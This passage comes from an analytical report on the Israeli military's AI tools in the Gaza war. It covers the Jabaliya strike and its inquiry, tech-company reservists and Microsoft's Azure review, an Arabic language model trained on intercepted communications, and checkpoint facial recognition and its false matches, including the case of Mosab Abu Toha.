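The army used the same method to kill Nofal, bombing a wide area because it did not know exactly where he was. According to the Times' sources, no one had used the audio tool in battle before the hunt for Biari, and no one has reported its use against Nofal. Commanders were evidently ready to approve this kind of attack without the tool.

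The strike on Jabaliya may still have depended on the tool. If the Times' sources are right, officers could not locate Biari until engineers improved it. Without it, the army might not have struck that day, or it might have found him another way and bombed a larger area. The public evidence is not enough to tell which would have happened. It is also unclear whether Halevi knew how analysts had arrived at the location, or how reliable he thought it was.

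The military's claim that people approve every strike is well supported in this case, because its highest-ranking officer reportedly approved this one himself. But the claim is a poor defence of the Jabaliya strike, since senior people reportedly considered the likely deaths and accepted them. The usual worry about AI in targeting is instead that officers approve whatever a machine suggests with little scrutiny, as Abraham's sources said of Lavender.

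### The inquiry

In April 2025, eighteen months after the strike, the military told the Times that it was still investigating. Reports in August 2026 described decisions in five cases from the war, following 150 reviews, and the Jabaliya strike was not one of the five.

The first sign of any findings came two months later, when the army told Haaretz that an investigation had revealed the unknown tunnels. That investigation had therefore examined at least the physical causes of the collapse. The army did not make clear whether this was the same inquiry as in April 2025 or whether that inquiry had ended. As of early December 2026, the military does not appear to have published a report, a death toll of its own or a decision on whether anyone broke the law.

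Israeli officers told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike afterwards. A.'s account suggests that Jabaliya was an exception and that the army has an internal estimate of about 250. Publishing that figure and the estimate Halevi saw before the strike would show how far off the planners were and whether the tunnels could explain the difference.

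## The Arabic language model, facial recognition and the reservists

Israel conscripts most of its Jewish citizens at 18 and can call them back for years afterwards, so the mobilisation of October 2023 included engineers from Google, Microsoft and Meta. Unit 8200 paired them with its enlisted soldiers through The Studio, which matched experts with AI projects. The enlisted soldiers presumably knew the unit's data and what its analysts needed, while the reservists brought knowledge of how large companies build AI. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, in +972 Magazine, quotes a security source who described that knowledge as "accessible only to a very exclusive group of companies worldwide".

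Avi Hasson of Startup Nation Central told Frenkel and Odenheimer that reservists from the three companies had become crucial to innovation in drones and data integration. He said they brought know-how and access to key technologies that the military did not have, but he did not name the technologies. "Access" could mean free software a reservist knew how to adapt, a commercial service the unit could buy, or something an employer owned. The companies' responsibility depends a good deal on which it was.

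### Reserve duty and company contracts

An engineer on reserve duty works under military command, and their employer does not choose the project. Israeli law also forbids companies from dismissing employees for serving. A company that sells the military a service, by contrast, signs a contract, sets terms of use and can stop supplying it.

Google relied on this distinction in its reply to the Times, saying that it has employees who do reserve duty in various countries and that their work as reservists is not connected to Google. +972 Magazine and Frenkel's earlier New York Times article, *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (2024), reported that other companies had different links to the tools.

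| Company | Reported link | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Employees served as reservists; officers used Google Photos to match faces | Reserve work is not connected to Google; Google Photos does not identify unknown people |
| Meta | Employees served as reservists | Declined to comment |
| Microsoft | Employees served as reservists; the company sold cloud and AI services | Declined to comment on the reservists |
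| AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models | Employees served as reservists | Confirmed that they worked on the language model |
| OpenAI | The military used its model through Microsoft's cloud | Declined to comment |
| Corsight, an Israeli facial recognition company | Supplied software for use in Gaza | Declined to comment |

Google Photos does not fit neatly into either category. It is a free consumer service, and the officers who described its use did not mention a special agreement with Google.

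In August 2025 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*, The Guardian found that Unit 8200 had its own customised area on Azure and that the system captured millions of mobile calls a day. Nine days after The Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a formal review and said that its terms prohibited such use (Microsoft, 2025).

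On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence for parts of the report. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had therefore disabled certain cloud storage and AI services. He referred only to a unit within Israel's defence ministry, but Lawfare identifies it as Unit 8200.

The inquiry ended in June 2026 with the same findings. Microsoft's final update, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, says that the company still provides the ministry with software, professional services, cloud computing and AI, including translation. Microsoft worked from its own business records and never looked at the ministry's stored content, so the inquiry could not establish what the unit did with the recordings or whether any of them helped to train the Arabic model. The update also cites press reports that the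 ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. If it did, the decision may have done little to limit the surveillance.

One of Microsoft's new measures is closely related to the question of reservists. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that the company would change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments.

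### Why spoken Arabic was hard to model

The military wanted its own version of ChatGPT almost as soon as OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, described the early work in a 2024 public lecture that +972 Magazine later uncovered. His team imagined AI agents that would read all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and predict the next terrorist. But OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or let the unit install it on an internal network with no internet connection.

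The available models also handled Arabic badly for this purpose. News, books and official documents use standard Arabic, but people speak dialects that differ from it and from one another in grammar and everyday vocabulary. "What do you want?" is roughly *madha turid* in standard Arabic, *shu biddak* in much of Lebanon and the Palestinian territories, and *ayiz eh* in Egypt. A model trained mostly on newspapers would miss much of a phone conversation between friends. Dialects also have no official spelling, so people write the same word in several ways.

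Developers elsewhere had little dialect text to train on, but Israel had decades of intercepted text messages, transcribed phone calls and social media posts. Sayedoff said the team had tried to gather "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic" and to build a model on "the dialects that hate us". The second remark suggests that at least one senior member of the project saw the people whose conversations it used as hostile.

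### From intercepted calls to a chatbot

The published accounts describe four main steps, though the officials did not give the model's design or size:

1. The unit assembled the text. One source told +972 Magazine that it came to 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance of Palestinians.
2. It trained a large language model on this text. Developers usually do this by having the model predict the next word over and over, until it has picked up the vocabulary, grammar and common associations of the language.
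3. It built a chatbot on top of the model, so that analysts could ask questions in Arabic.
4. It joined the chatbot to databases of images and videos, which let analysts run complex searches across them as well as through text.

The 100 billion words of text, if divided evenly, would come to about 18,000 words for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, or two hours of talk at 150 words a minute. The real distribution must have been very uneven, and The Jerusalem Post reported that the training data also included Lebanese dialects.

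Most of these conversations had no intelligence value. A security source gave +972 Magazine the example of someone phoning a friend to say he was waiting outside the school. An analyst would ignore the call, but it was "gold" for training the model because it showed how people actually talk. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the unit was taking highly personal information from people not suspected of a crime to train a tool that might later help establish suspicion against others.

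The intended uses went well beyond translation. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of AI21 Labs, said an officer could ask such a chatbot whether two people had ever met or whether someone had committed a particular act. To answer, the software might have to combine fragments from many calls and messages. Goshen also warned that language models often produce answers that make no sense.

An analyst could check an answer quickly if the chatbot displayed the messages behind it. Otherwise, the analyst would have to repeat much of the search by hand. The officials did not say whether the Israeli tool displayed these messages. Displaying them matters more for the tool's reliability than the number of words in its training data.

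The two main accounts differ on timing. Frenkel and Odenheimer's sources said officers created the model in the first few months of the war. +972 Magazine's sources said the unit was still training it in the second half of 2024, and the magazine could not establish whether anyone was using it. Both accounts could be right, since developers often keep training a model after releasing an early version. Alternatively, some of the officers who spoke to the Times may have been describing the smaller language models the unit already used for transcription, translation and keyword searches.

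### Reactions to the killing of Nasrallah

The only specific operation in which sources say the chatbot played a part was outside Gaza. On 27 September 2024 an Israeli airstrike on Beirut killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and political party. Three Israeli officers told Frenkel and Odenheimer that the chatbot then analysed responses across the Arabic-speaking world. It distinguished between dialects within Lebanon, which helped Israel judge whether there was public pressure for a counterstrike.

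Dialect is useful here because the same angry sentence means different things depending on who wrote it. A call for revenge from southern Lebanon, where Hezbollah has much of its support, might put pressure on the movement's leaders, while the same call from Morocco probably would not. Posts often carry no reliable location, but vocabulary and spelling can give a rough idea of where a writer comes from.

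It is only a rough idea, however, because people move, marry into other regions and imitate the way others write. Those who post after an assassination are also a poor sample of the population, since many people stay silent out of fear or indifference. Even a perfect reading of Lebanese opinion would have given Israel only part of the answer. The largest immediate retaliation came from Iran, which fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October and named Nasrallah's killing as one of its reasons.

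The officers did not say what the chatbot concluded, whether it was right, or whether any commander acted on it. The episode is good evidence that the unit used the tool for a task that suited its training data, but it does not show how well the tool performed.

### Slang, borrowed words and pipes

Two officers said that the chatbot sometimes failed to recognise modern slang and English words written in Arabic letters. Both weaknesses are predictable. A collection that goes back decades contains a lot of old slang and relatively little recent slang. Borrowed words are spelled inconsistently because Arabic lacks letters for some English sounds. For example, people spell "group", as in a WhatsApp group, in several ways, one of which is identical to the Arabic word for sunset.

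One of the two officers said that intelligence officers who knew the different dialects had to review and correct the chatbot's work. Sayedoff's team had hoped to replace intelligence officers altogether.

The chatbot also returned wrong search results, such as photographs of pipes when analysts wanted guns. The image software may have mistaken pipes for gun barrels, which look similar in blurry pictures, or the confusion may have come from the Arabic word *masura*, which means both a pipe and a gun barrel. The two intelligence officers who described these errors still said the tool made research and analysis considerably faster.

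The newspaper's example, a photograph of a pipe, may be the least worrying kind of error because it is easy to catch. Analysts would find it much harder to notice a photograph of a gun that the search failed to return, or a plausible but false statement that two men had met.

In the West Bank, people with the right skills do not always check the language models' output. Sources told +972 Magazine that the smaller models give commanders raw intelligence in Hebrew, so they can choose suspects for arrest without knowing Arabic or going through Unit 8200's language centres. One model searches for words that suggest "troublemaking". A source said that sometimes "it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month". Several sources said that a vague suspicion is often enough for administrative detention, which lets Israel hold someone for six months at a time without charge or trial.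 A misread slang word could therefore do serious harm, though the investigation did not document such a case.

The military did not answer detailed questions from +972 Magazine. It said only that professionals lead a rigorous process to ensure the intelligence is as accurate as possible.

### Cameras at the checkpoints

Israel had used facial recognition in the West Bank and East Jerusalem before the war but had no such system in Gaza. As the ground invasion pushed people south, soldiers set up checkpoints on the main roads, with cameras that sent high-resolution images to a facial recognition program. Other soldiers carried cameras with the same technology.

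Facial recognition software usually turns each face into a list of numbers that describes its features, then compares that list with those for stored photographs. It gives each pair a similarity score and reports a match if the score exceeds a set threshold. A scarf, a shadow or a turned head removes some of the information, so the software may miss a wanted man or match a stranger to his photograph. Emelie Andersin notes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that poor lighting, movement and awkward angles make false matches more likely, and that these conditions are common in Gaza.

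Corsight advertised that its software worked with less than half of a face visible, and its president wrote that it could handle darkness, poor quality and extreme angles. But an Israeli officer told The New York Times in 2024 that Unit 8200 found the software struggled with grainy footage and obscured faces, and that it wrongly identified some people as having links to Hamas. Officers then uploaded a database of known people to Google Photos and used its search function to find matches. One officer said Google Photos was better than other technology at recognising partly hidden faces, but the military kept Corsight's software because it was customisable.

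Frenkel and Odenheimer reported a year later that the system still sometimes had trouble with obscured faces. Two intelligence officers told them that this led to the arrest and interrogation of Palestinians whom the software had mistakenly flagged.

Neither the military nor the officers gave an error rate, and a single percentage would not be enough to judge the system. For example, if the software wrongly matches two different faces once in a million comparisons and compares each person who walks past with a wanted list of 10,000 names, each person not on the list has about a 1 percent chance of at least one false match. If 10,000 people pass the checkpoint, the software will wrongly flag about 100 of them. If 50 people in the crowd are on the list and the software recognises 45, more than two-thirds of its alerts will be wrong.

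Poor images could make this much worse. If they raised the false match rate to one in 100,000, the software would wrongly flag about 950 people. A longer list also leads to more false matches, and the military's list was probably long. One officer told The New York Times that the guidelines on whom to stop were intentionally broad. Interrogators asked Palestinian prisoners to name people in their communities who they thought belonged to Hamas, and the military then searched for those people.

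### Independent accounts of arrests

In *Hostilities in the Gaza Strip and Israel*, an update of 23 November 2023 from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office, displaced people described an unstaffed checkpoint where soldiers directed them from a distance through two structures. They had to show their identity cards and undergo what appeared to be a facial recognition scan. Israeli forces arrested some of those passing through. Families told UN monitors that soldiers had held some women for several hours and others for days before releasing them.

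The UN's account is strong evidence that the checkpoints existed and the arrests took place, because it came from people with no access to Israeli intelligence, four months before the first Times article on the program. But the UN did not report why soldiers detained anyone, so its account cannot confirm that the software made mistakes.

The best-documented individual case is that of the poet Mosab Abu Toha, whom soldiers detained on 19 November 2023 as he walked south with his wife and children. In his New Yorker essay *A Palestinian Poet's Perilous Journey Out of Gaza*, Abu Toha recalls that a soldier called him out of the crowd, identifying him by his black backpack and the red-haired boy in his arms. Half an hour later he heard his full name, although he had not shown anyone his identity card. Soldiers blindfolded him, kicked him in the face and stomach, and took him to a detention centre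 in Israel. After an interrogation, a soldier told him, "We are sorry about the mistake." Israel held him for 54 hours, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (*Mosab Abu Toha*).

Three Israeli intelligence officials told The New York Times that cameras had scanned his face and that an AI program found him on a list of wanted people. The software had identified him correctly. He was on the list because someone in his home town had named him as a Hamas operative, but officers said his file contained no specific intelligence to explain the accusation. This agrees with his essay, in which a soldier tells him that captured Hamas members had named him. When he asks for proof, the soldier slaps him and demands proof that he is not in Hamas.

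His case is therefore a poor example of facial recognition mistaking one person for another, although retellings could easily present it as one. A more accurate camera would also have identified him. The military said at the time that it had intelligence about contacts between "several civilians" and terrorist organisations, a statement vague enough to be true even if the military had no evidence against him in particular.

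No public account appears to name anyone whom soldiers detained because the software matched their face to the wrong person. The claim that this happened still depends on anonymous Israeli officers, but it is quite believable because the technical problem is well known. Detainees would also have little chance of discovering such an error, since they don't see the alert on the screen. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the program had picked out hundreds of Palestinians, but the number of wrong alerts is unknown.

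### When someone checks the result

The language model and the checkpoint cameras can both be wrong, but people usually have more time to correct the language model's errors. An analyst who receives a picture of a pipe can discard it and search again in a few minutes. A traveller whom the cameras wrongly flag may be blindfolded in a truck before anyone looks at the evidence, and in Abu Toha's case the check consisted largely of interrogating him.

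Soldiers at the checkpoint could easily catch some errors, such as when the software's match differs from the name on a man's identity card. But a soldier may decide that the card is forged. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people kept trusting automated results even when other information contradicted them. Soldiers also risk far more blame for letting a militant go than for detaining a civilian for two days, which encourages them to detain people whenever there is doubt.

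An identity card would not have helped Abu Toha, because it showed the same name that facial recognition had given him. Someone would have had to ask why his name was on the list before soldiers acted on it. Security officials assured Ben Kimon in September 2026 that at least two people examine every target, but they were referring to airstrikes, not detentions.

The cameras might still have prevented some arrests. Without them, soldiers could have detained every man of fighting age. Abu Toha describes a line of young men, including a sobbing farmer, whom soldiers had pulled from the crowd seemingly at random. A reliable system could have cleared such people quickly. The military could only find out whether this one did by comparing how many people soldiers detained with and without the cameras, and how many in each group turned out to have no connection to Hamas.
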